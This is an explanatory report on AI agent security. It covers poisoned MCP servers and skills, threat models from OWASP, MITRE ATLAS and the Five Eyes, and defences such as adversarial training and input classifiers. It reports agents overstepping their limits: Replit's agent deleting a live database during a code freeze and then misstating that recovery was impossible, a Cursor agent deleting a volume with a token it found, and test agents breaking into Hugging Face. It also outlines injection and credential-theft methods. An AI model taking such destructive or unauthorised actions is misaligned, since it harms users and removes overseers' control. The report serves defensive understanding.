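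getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* reports that Ox asked Anthropic for four changes to MCP, including signed statements that marketplaces would verify, and that Anthropic declined all four. Signing would have made tampering easier to detect, but a dishonest publisher could still have signed a false statement.

A component inventory lists the software on a company's machines. It does not show whether a tool is safe, but after the skills.sh campaign, a company with a good inventory could have found the affected computers and deleted the skills. SecureWorld points out that most existing inventory tools miss whatever an agent loads as it works. A useful inventory for agents would have to record what the harness loads in each session. For a hosted MCP server, even that record would include only the server's name and address, not its code.

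Directories vary in how much they check. Ox submitted a harmless test version of a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The sample was small but included major marketplaces. Human review would still make a campaign like ClawHavoc harder, because an attacker could no longer add hundreds of skills at once.

Verifying publishers addresses the copies on skills.sh and the impostor behind postmark-mcp. But Ox could find the owner of the source code for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so many servers may have nobody to verify. Verifying a name also doesn't reveal who controls the account today, as the 925 hijacked skills show.

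For Li and colleagues, a deeper obstacle is that a skill's list of tools is optional, so a reviewer has no binding set of permissions to compare with the skill's purpose. By contrast, each ChatGPT plugin came with a binding declaration of the operations it offered, and OpenAI reviewed plugins using both automated and human checks. Few developers or users adopted plugins, partly because writing the declaration required programming skill, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

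## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

Most of the incidents described so far began with an attacker. Agents have also deleted data and broken into computers when nobody had told them to. A harmful action by an agent can have three causes:

- **An attacker's instruction.** Text from outside leads the agent to act for the attacker, as in EchoLeak.
- **An error in pursuing a benign request.** The agent does the kind of thing its user wanted but gets it wrong, like the hypothetical support agent that refunded $4,800 for a $48 order.
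- **A departure from the agent's limits.** The agent takes a step that nobody requested and that its operator had ruled out.

"Departure" describes what the agent did without implying a motive. An agent can cross a limit because the model misjudged the situation, so errors and departures overlap. Some classifications don't separate them. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, presents a 2021 scheme that divides AI failures into intentional and unintentional ones. The scheme lists both "unauthorized decisions" and user error as unintentional. The distinction is still useful, because a departure shows that a limit the operator was relying on did not hold.

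### The Replit deletion

Replit's agent builds applications from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was nine days into building an app with it when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and Replit gave users no way to enforce it.

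The agent was allowed to change the app's code and run commands on its database. Replit used one database for both development and the live app, so the access the agent needed for building and testing also let it delete live data. Lemkin's team had not realised that development and the live app shared a database. If the agent had only had access to a test copy, it could not have deleted live records, even if it had ignored all eleven warnings.

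It is less clear why the model wrote the deletion command. Some database queries had come back empty, and when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". The model generated that explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

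According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. This is a simpler explanation than SaaStr's, which describes the agent's behavior as an attempt at concealment. The Stack, which was less sympathetic to Lemkin, quoted a description of the rollback feature as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

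Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development one. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin was also to receive compensation. SaaStr welcomed the separation but pointed out that users still could not enforce a code freeze.

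### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. In response, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so they were lost too.

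The permission came from a token, a string of characters that a program uses like a password. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found the token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, of Railway, explains that the company's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the interface.

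Replit had given its agent the access it misused, but PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it for its task. In that respect, PocketOS's agent more clearly exceeded its instructions. It is less clear whether it broke a written rule. The rule in Crane's account prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. A human contractor would have understood that the rule's purpose also covered the volume.

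The agent probably misjudged the consequences of the deletion as well as crossing an unwritten limit. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

### Agents under test that reached real organisations

Replit's and PocketOS's agents damaged their users' systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

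Other laboratories then disclosed similar incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing, published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, several other companies and an Australian government health portal. Parnes writes that none of these parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Based on his own tally, he believes the true number of incidents is probably above 80.

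The incidents differ in how far the agents departed from their instructions. Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its harness and operations. Its models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the live internet. The models may have been attacking what their instructions described as practice targets. OpenAI's agents, however, targeted a company outside their task.

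Until then, most work on agent security had assumed an outside attacker who misuses an agent's authority. These disclosures showed that the agent itself could be the source of an attack, even against organisations that use no agents. A company can remove the risk of another EchoLeak by switching off its email assistant, but it has no control over an agent that another organisation is testing. Still, the agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were taking hacking tests, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do anything similar.

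### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies gave these events an official name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, which sets technical standards. Their guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*), so the guidance applies to agents that exist today.

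An "SI control incident" has three elements:

1. One or more agents take significant uninstructed actions. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
2. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, which may be explicit or implicit.
3. The operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

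The actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation. If they almost happened, the event is a near-miss. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger. The agencies treat such actions as instructed.

Another footnote distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment might cause a control incident without any break-in.

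Here is how the definition applies to the cases discussed so far:

| Case | Who directed the harmful action? | What limit did the agent cross? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An attacker | Microsoft's restrictions on sharing data | No |
| $4,800 refund | The company wanted a refund, but of $48 | None stated | Probably not |
| Replit | Nobody | An explicit code freeze | Yes |
| PocketOS | Nobody | The implied scope of a staging task | Yes |
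| Hugging Face | Nobody | The boundaries of the test | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic wanted attacks, but only in a simulation | The intended targets | Arguable |

The definition applies regardless of why the model acted. The PocketOS deletion counts even if it resulted from a mistake, as long as it crossed an implicit limit. This makes the definition easier to apply, because records are more reliable evidence of what an agent was supposed to do than of why it did something else.

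The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply when agents message each other. If several agents under test attack a company, and one joined in because of a message from another, then the other agent directed it. The phrase "one or more" lets investigators treat the whole group as the source, as long as no outsider was behind the messages. The classification is less obvious when the agents belong to different companies. If one company's agent exceeds its task and persuades another company's agent to hand over files, the first company has had a control incident and the second has arguably suffered a prompt injection.

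### When the logs do not reveal the cause

Imagine an accounting firm discovers that its agent emailed a client list to an unfamiliar address overnight. The user had asked for a summary of overdue invoices. The log contains the request, every tool call and every result. Before sending the list, the agent read 40 emails and a web page.

All three causes fit this record. One of the emails could have contained an injected instruction. The agent could have mistaken the address for a colleague's while trying to share the summary. Or the model could have decided to send the list despite the firm's rules against it.

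The investigators would first search the emails and the page for an instruction. If they found one, they would still have to show that it affected what the agent did. They could disconnect the mail tool and rerun the task from the saved context, with and without the suspicious text. They would need to do this many times, because outputs vary between runs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this difficulty. If the agent tried to send the list in 18 of 20 runs with the text and only one of 20 without it, the injection would be the likely cause. If it tried in three of 20 runs with the text and two of 20 without it, the injection would not explain much.

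Finding no instruction would be harder to interpret, because investigators would have to rule out several other causes before calling the action uninstructed. The web page might have changed since the agent read it, as the one behind AIR's fake skill did. The agent might have saved an instruction in its memory weeks earlier. A backdoored model might have reacted to a harmless-looking phrase. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) says that existing incident response frameworks do not adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

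The October guidance would help the firm collect evidence. According to the National Law Review's summary, it recommends tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct tool calls and reasoning traces (the working notes a model writes before it acts). It also recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Parnes adds that investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim to check against the logs of the systems it acted on.

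Those logs may not last long enough. Parnes notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach, which would leave six days to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and such logs would be gone by then.

The accounting firm can stop the agent, revoke its credentials, save the logs and warn its clients before it knows the cause. The agencies' definition has no category for an unknown cause, so the firm should record the cause as undetermined until the evidence supports a category.

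### The objection from the victim's side

Parnes calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. The accounting firm's clients have lost the same data whether the agent followed instructions in a stranger's email or acted without any instruction. He argues that when an agent breaks into an organisation, the organisation has suffered an intrusion and should report it as one. He also objects that the guidance recommends monitoring models, harnesses, computers and networks but not the accounts and access tokens through which agents act.

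He co-founded Mitiga, which sells software for investigating attacks on cloud accounts, so his proposed remedy is close to his company's product. Other critics have similar interests. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* quotes David Soto, head of security at Trellix, which sells software for detecting attacks, and Chris Harris of DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. Soto describes the government's efforts as "barely starting", and Harris expects agents to become a bigger insider threat.

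Parnes is right that the victim's first steps are the same in each case. But guidance on ordinary cybersecurity response still covers prompt injection, despite the exclusion. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST had proposed a similar division at its workshop in May.

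The categories are kept apart because they call for different work after an incident. After an injection, investigators need to find the attacker and warn others who may receive the same text. After an uninstructed action, there is no attacker to find, but the same model could do the same thing for another customer, so its developer has to look for similar behaviour in other agents. If the incident happened during training, the guidance also warns against a recovery that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect.

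Combined incident figures do not separate attacks from failures by the agents themselves. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. If that share rose next year, the figure alone would not show whether attackers had become more active or agents less reliable.

The labels may also affect who pays for an incident. The National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to blame an injection, and customers whose security let it through a reason to blame the model. Victims can avoid most of this dispute by reporting what happened to their systems without naming a cause. For the same event, Hugging Face could correctly report an intrusion and OpenAI a control incident.

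## The threat models the field has written down

The definition of a control incident is useful after something has gone wrong, but an organisation needs a threat model before then. Four published schemes provide material for one. A team building an agent can use a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, to decide which risks to check first. A researcher can use Kim and colleagues' survey to work out what an attacker in a given position could do. A manager considering agents can use guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. An investigator can use ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, to describe an attack step by step.

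### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the ten headings in order. The descriptions below draw partly on summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. The illustrative examples are not OWASP's.

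| Code | Risk | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak's email to Copilot |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Notion's agent putting client data into a search |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials | PocketOS's agent using a token it found |
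| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plugin or other agent changes behaviour or exposes data | The copied skills on skills.sh |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that its operator did not intend | The web page that made Auto-GPT overwrite its sandbox settings |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false knowledge or instructions that affect later work | The false memory in ChatGPT |
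| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or reads messages between agents | A forged approval from a "manager" agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A wrong stock count that triggers orders, then payments |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People accept harmful output or requests because they trust the agent | A user approving a dangerous command by reflex |
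| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | Replit's agent deleting a database during a freeze |

Most of the first six entries have a counterpart in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications. Prompt injection was first on that list. Goal hijack overlaps with much of it but emphasizes what the agent does afterwards. The older list also included excessive agency, where an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The agentic list mostly divides that problem between tool misuse and privilege abuse.

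The last four entries are largely new. Three of the older headings have no direct successor: misinformation, system prompt leaks, and unbounded consumption, in which heavy use runs up costs or makes a service unavailable. These problems still affect agents, so a team needs both lists.

Aikido attributes the new list to several properties of agents, such as combining tools and other agents while running and reusing memory across sessions and users. It also describes "least agency", a principle OWASP introduced with the list, which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This differs from least privilege because an email assistant that must ask before sending each message has less agency than one that sends freely, even though both have the same permission to send mail.

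### Attackers' positions in Kim and colleagues' survey

Kim and colleagues start from the attacker's access to the agent and describe six routes of attack, which they call vectors.

| Attacker's position | Vector | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| External: can change only things the agent may read or use | Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in web pages or documents |
| | Malicious data injection | Plants harmful data that contains no instructions, such as a false account number |
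| | Tool poisoning and manipulation | Puts instructions in a tool's name or description, or harmful code in the tool |
| User-level: can write to the agent's input | Direct prompt injection | Adds instructions to otherwise harmless input |
| Internal: can reach the agent's components | Model poisoning | Builds a backdoor into the model |
| | Memory poisoning | Changes the agent's memory, or leaks data from it |

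An attacker's category depends only on their access at the time of the attack. Someone who spends months practising on a copy of the model is still an external attacker if they can only edit a web page when they attack.

The survey's seven risks form a chain. The first is the many untrusted interfaces through which material reaches an agent. That material can lead to three failures in the model: following the wrong instructions, letting data flow from any input to any output, and making mistakes or inventing facts. Those failures can lead to three kinds of harm: leaks of private data, unauthorised actions or corrupted data, and exhausted resources. Kim and colleagues trace EchoLeak along this chain, from an untrusted email through an unsafe data flow to a leak.

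Some attacks involve more than one attacker position. The survey lists memory poisoning under internal attackers, who can manipulate the memory directly. But the attacker who planted a false memory in ChatGPT had no internal access. In the survey's scheme, that attack would start as an indirect injection and only later affect memory. A defender who reads the table too literally might conclude that memory can be poisoned only after a break-in.

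### The Five Eyes' categories

Six agencies from the five countries released their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to a CISA notice (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five categories and illustrates them with hypothetical scenarios.

| Category | What it covers | Scenario or example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
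| Privilege | Excessive permissions, stolen or forged identities | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Poor choices made when setting up the system | An agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can rely on an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | Misread goals, deception, unexpected abilities and manipulation by attackers | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts |
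| Structural | Problems that arise from connections between agents, tools and data | Agents repeatedly hand a task to each other, strain the system and then choose a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Unclear causes, incomplete records and inaccurate output | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

The agencies' examples show how much the categories overlap. In one scenario, listed under behaviour, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent did what it was told, and it could delete the logs because the company had given it write access to almost the whole file system and let someone outside the privileged IT group direct it. An auditor could just as reasonably list the case under privilege.

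The categories are more useful for discussing an agent before adopting it than for labeling incidents. Someone planning a procurement agent could ask what it can access, how it was set up, how it might misread its goal, what it is connected to and who could trace how a bad payment happened. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out many of the coding and email agents already in use.

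### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) organises attacks by tactics and techniques. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In autumn 2025, MITRE began adding techniques specific to agents, starting with 14 developed with the security company Zenity. Version 2026.07 covers agents in much more detail.

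Many entries have a maturity rating. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for a "Realized" rating, so the rating does not mean that a technique is common.

In July 2026 MITRE divided tool poisoning into three types:

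- Poisoned definitions and instructions, including a skill's instruction file, have the rating Demonstrated. Invariant Labs' calculator is of this type.
- Poisoned code is Realized. MITRE cites Koi's report on postmark-mcp and notes that the model need not follow any malicious instruction.
- Poisoned responses, in which a malicious tool returns text meant to steer the model, are only Feasible.

A harmless tool that fetches an attacker's text belongs under a separate technique. ContextCrush, in which Cursor retrieved poisoned documentation, seems to fit there. MITRE rates that technique Feasible, which looks too low for an attack that worked on a widely used product. MITRE also suggests that a skill used only to deliver ordinary malware may be better described as a malicious package than a poisoned tool. Some skills in the ClawHavoc campaign would then be borderline cases, since they told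 agents to download and run a conventional password stealer.

### One stolen key under all four schemes

Suppose an attacker publishes a skill for writing release notes, and a developer at a small firm installs it. When the developer asks for release notes, the coding agent writes good ones, but the skill's instructions also lead it to read a cloud access key from its own settings file and send the key to an outside server.

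| Scheme | Closest heading | Other headings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse |
| Kim and colleagues | External attacker using tool poisoning | Four of the seven risks, from untrusted interfaces to private data leakage |
| Five Eyes | Structural, because of the third-party component | All four other categories |
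| ATLAS | None; the incident is a sequence of techniques | See below |

The Five Eyes categories all apply. The agent could read a key it did not need for release notes, which is a privilege problem. Nobody vetted the skill before installation, which is a configuration problem. The guidance classifies manipulation by prompt injection as a behaviour problem. The log may not show which skill's instructions led the agent to read the key, which is an accountability problem.

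In ATLAS, an investigator could record the incident like this:

1. The attacker publishes the skill (Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools, rated Realized).
2. The developer installs it (AI Supply Chain Compromise).
3. The agent follows the skill's instructions (AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions, rated Demonstrated).
4. The agent reads the key (Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, rated Demonstrated).
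5. The agent sends the key out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, rated Realized).

A defender can intervene at five places in a sequence like this. MITRE (2026) used the same approach on OpenClaw, mapping attacks against it to ATLAS and looking for techniques that attackers depend on repeatedly. Blocking one of those techniques would disrupt several attacks.

Kim and colleagues' scheme fits less neatly. Their literature search ended in October 2025, the month Anthropic introduced skills, and their definition of tool poisoning mentions names, descriptions and code but not a separate file of instructions. They also list indirect injection, data injection and memory poisoning as routes to a leak of private data but leave out tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs had already used to steal a private key in April 2025.

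A small change to the incident would change its classification more in some schemes than in others. If the skill's instructions were harmless but it contained a script that stole the key, the model would not have followed a malicious instruction, so goal hijack in OWASP's list would no longer fit, and unexpected code execution would become relevant. In ATLAS, step 3 would move from poisoned instructions to poisoned code. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, the attack would still be tool poisoning by an external attacker, and the Five Eyes categories would hardly change.

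All four schemes treat third-party tools as a way in for attackers and stolen credentials as a serious result. They differ in whether a heading names a cause, a missing safeguard or a consequence, so one event can fit several headings. If a company recorded ten incidents like this one under all four OWASP headings that fit, it would have 40 entries. Anyone comparing such totals would need to know whether they are counts of incidents or of headings.

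### Cases that fit poorly

The support agent's $4,800 refund for a $48 order is harder to classify because there was no attacker. ATLAS doesn't cover it, since every technique describes something an adversary does. Even its entry for destroying data through an agent's tools, which sounds like the Replit deletion, is about adversaries. Kim and colleagues would classify the refund as a model mistake leading to an unauthorised action, but none of their six vectors would apply. The Five Eyes guidance covers factual mistakes under accountability, an odd category for a payment error. OWASP's tool misuse category comes close, but TechRepublic's summary attributes such misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs, and the refund may have involved none of these.

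OWASP's list also has no heading for attacks that exhaust an agent's budget or computing power, though cascading failures could cover some of them. Kim and colleagues include such attacks, as do the Five Eyes agencies. Only the Five Eyes guidance makes poor records a separate category of risk. The survey leaves out attacks that extract information from a model's internals, because giving the model tools does not make those attacks worse.

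None of the schemes includes estimates of how often each type of attack happens. An organisation can use them to check that it has not forgotten a type of attack, but not to decide whether to spend more on vetting skills or filtering email.

### The evidence behind the schemes

OWASP's list rests mainly on expert judgement. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from a company that sells security software, claims that the list comes from real incidents in 2025, "not projections". Its three examples are EchoLeak, the Amazon Q compromise and the Replit deletion. But EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and the malicious prompt in Amazon Q never ran. Only the Replit deletion did the damage described, and it involved no attacker. The examples show that the weaknesses exist, but they can't show that these ten risks are the most critical or that goal hijack deserves first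 place.

Kim and colleagues' scheme has the most transparent method. They searched academic papers and web documents from 2023 to October 2025 and selected 128, of which 51 present attacks and 60 present defences. The scheme therefore reflects what researchers chose to study. According to the survey itself, most earlier work concentrated on particular attacks or components, mainly prompt injection. Academics have less to publish about common but dull problems, such as an agent with an old token that nobody revoked.

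The Five Eyes guidance relies on the agencies' judgement and cites no incident data. The agencies may know of cases they cannot discuss, but readers cannot check this. The agencies also warn that OWASP's language-model list and ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. The warning was already out of date for ATLAS, which had included agent techniques for more than six months. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which is in the guidance's own reading list.

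ATLAS uses incidents most directly, and its ratings let readers separate attacks that criminals have used from laboratory results. But a rating depends on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. An attack that leaves clear evidence, such as a malicious package in a public registry, is more likely to reach the top rating than an injection that disappears with the agent's context.

The schemes share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and colleagues consulted ATLAS and OWASP's earlier list when they designed theirs, and the Five Eyes agencies refer readers to both. ATLAS cites Invariant Labs and Koi, two companies whose products address the attacks they reported. If all four schemes list tool poisoning, that is partly because a few influential reports reached many readers.

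### Agents as targets and agents as weapons

The Frontier Model Forum limits agent security to cases where someone has deployed an agent for a benign purpose. Its definition covers attacks on these agents and accidental harm to their users, but not criminals using their own agents to attack other people's computers.

ATLAS covers techniques on both sides of the Forum's boundary. In one that falls within it, an attacker takes over an agent the victim already runs and uses it to pass commands into the victim's network. In another, which falls outside it, the attacker launches a new agent inside the victim's systems. An attacker's use of a model to write commands for malware also falls outside the boundary. MITRE reports that APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, did this with a model hosted on Hugging Face.

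By late 2026, attackers were using ready-made software for this purpose. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* describes advice from CISA about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use agents to carry out much of an intrusion. State-sponsored groups and extortion gangs use them. CISA said in November that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, though the article gives no total.

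CISA's main recommendations are to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates, use login methods that resist phishing, limit permissions and divide networks into separate parts. It also advises organisations to get better at detecting automated intrusions and to practise their response. Even an organisation that has never used an AI agent needs all of these measures. Limiting permissions, known as least privilege, restricts what an intruder can reach with a stolen account. Agent security uses the same principle to limit what the organisation's own agent can do.

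The frameworks change which targets are worth attacking. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, a security company, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An agent can examine a small company's forgotten websites and old code with little effort, and it can steal data within minutes of getting in. Roth notes that defenders may receive an alert in seconds but can take an hour to decide to shut down an important system. He therefore recommends removing any exposed service that an organisation can't justify keeping.

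For now, the frameworks tend to favour speed over stealth. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre suggests setting traps, such as fake servers that no legitimate user would visit, because an agent moving quickly is likely to trigger them. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that such traps will have to change as the frameworks do.

The Forum's boundary makes practical sense, because protecting an email assistant from injected text and protecting a network from an intruder require different work. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fits on neither side. OpenAI was running a test, not a criminal operation, so the agents were not weapons in the Forum's sense. Hugging Face was not the agents' user, so the break-in also falls outside the Forum's description of accidental harm. Yet Hugging Face needed the same defences that CISA recommends against criminals.

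## Training and filtering models to resist injected instructions

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to ignore instructions from unauthorised sources and by adding filters to catch attacks the model would otherwise follow. Both controls are probabilistic, so they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. How much they help depends on the attacker, because a defence that stops every known injection may do little against someone who studies it and writes a new one.

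### Teaching a model whose instructions count

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's context. The developer's system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's request and then by anything a tool returns. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to prioritize instructions in this order.

Some training examples contain conflicts between instructions from different ranks. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise a message that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. The training teaches the model to write the summary it would have written without that order. Other examples teach it to follow harmless instructions from lower ranks, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, so that it doesn't learn to ignore everyone but the developer.

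Training makes the model likely to follow this ranking but does not guarantee it, so an injection unlike the training examples may still succeed. The ranking also fits some legitimate tasks badly. A user who asks a coding agent to fix the bug described in a report wants it to act on a stranger's text to some extent, but the ranking does not define how far the agent should go.

### Training against a simulated attacker

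Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. In its simplest form, a developer collects known injections and trains the model to continue the user's task when its input contains one. The model may then resist only attacks that resemble the ones collected. In a stronger form, a second model keeps writing new attacks during training.

OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an internal model. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning. This makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

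1. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as uploading private data to an outside server, and writes an injection.
2. A defending model works on its own task with the injection in its input.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack causes a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.
4. The training adjusts both models and starts another round. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks to keep earning rewards.

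OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public hacking competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in some of the scenarios it had not trained on. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, while people had succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent, cutting the price of a stocked item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on these attacks. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

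The result was less impressive on an outside benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these scores from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The two companies' figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of injection. They suggest that a model can become very good at resisting the attacker it trained with but hardly any better at resisting other attacks.

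### Marking untrusted text

The harness can also mark retrieved text so that the model can tell where it came from. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, can do this by changing the text itself. For example, the harness might replace every space in an incoming email with an unusual character and tell the model to read text in this form but never treat it as instructions. An attacker can't get around this by adding a fake "end of email" line, because the harness marks that line too. A simpler technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

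Neither technique requires retraining, but the model still has to follow the explanation of the marks, which it reads in the same sequence of tokens as the injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detection product called Prompt Shields.

### Classifiers on inputs, actions and activations

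A classifier in this setting is a separate model, usually much smaller than the agent's model, that scores text for signs of an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the harness blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate text.

An input classifier checks emails, web pages and tool results before the agent reads them, but it often lacks the context to judge them. For example, a request to pay an invoice into a new bank account could come from a supplier or a thief. An output classifier checks the agent's reply or its proposed tool call, and can compare the call with what the user asked for. No check follows it, so the harness carries out any harmful call it misses.

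Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise patterns in them. In principle, a probe could detect that a model has begun to treat a document as a command, even if the wording looks innocent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, leave open whether probes can catch attacks that are not visible in the agent's final answer.

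Developers often combine these checks. Claude's auto mode has one layer that examines what the model reads and another that reviews risky actions before they run, as The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains. If a model follows 1% of injections and a filter misses 10%, only 0.1% get through, provided the two failures are unrelated. But an injection that reads like a routine business request is more likely than others to get past both.

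### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, attackers study the defence and rewrite their attacks until one works. The two tests can give very different results for the same model, as they did in the January 2025 government test of Claude.

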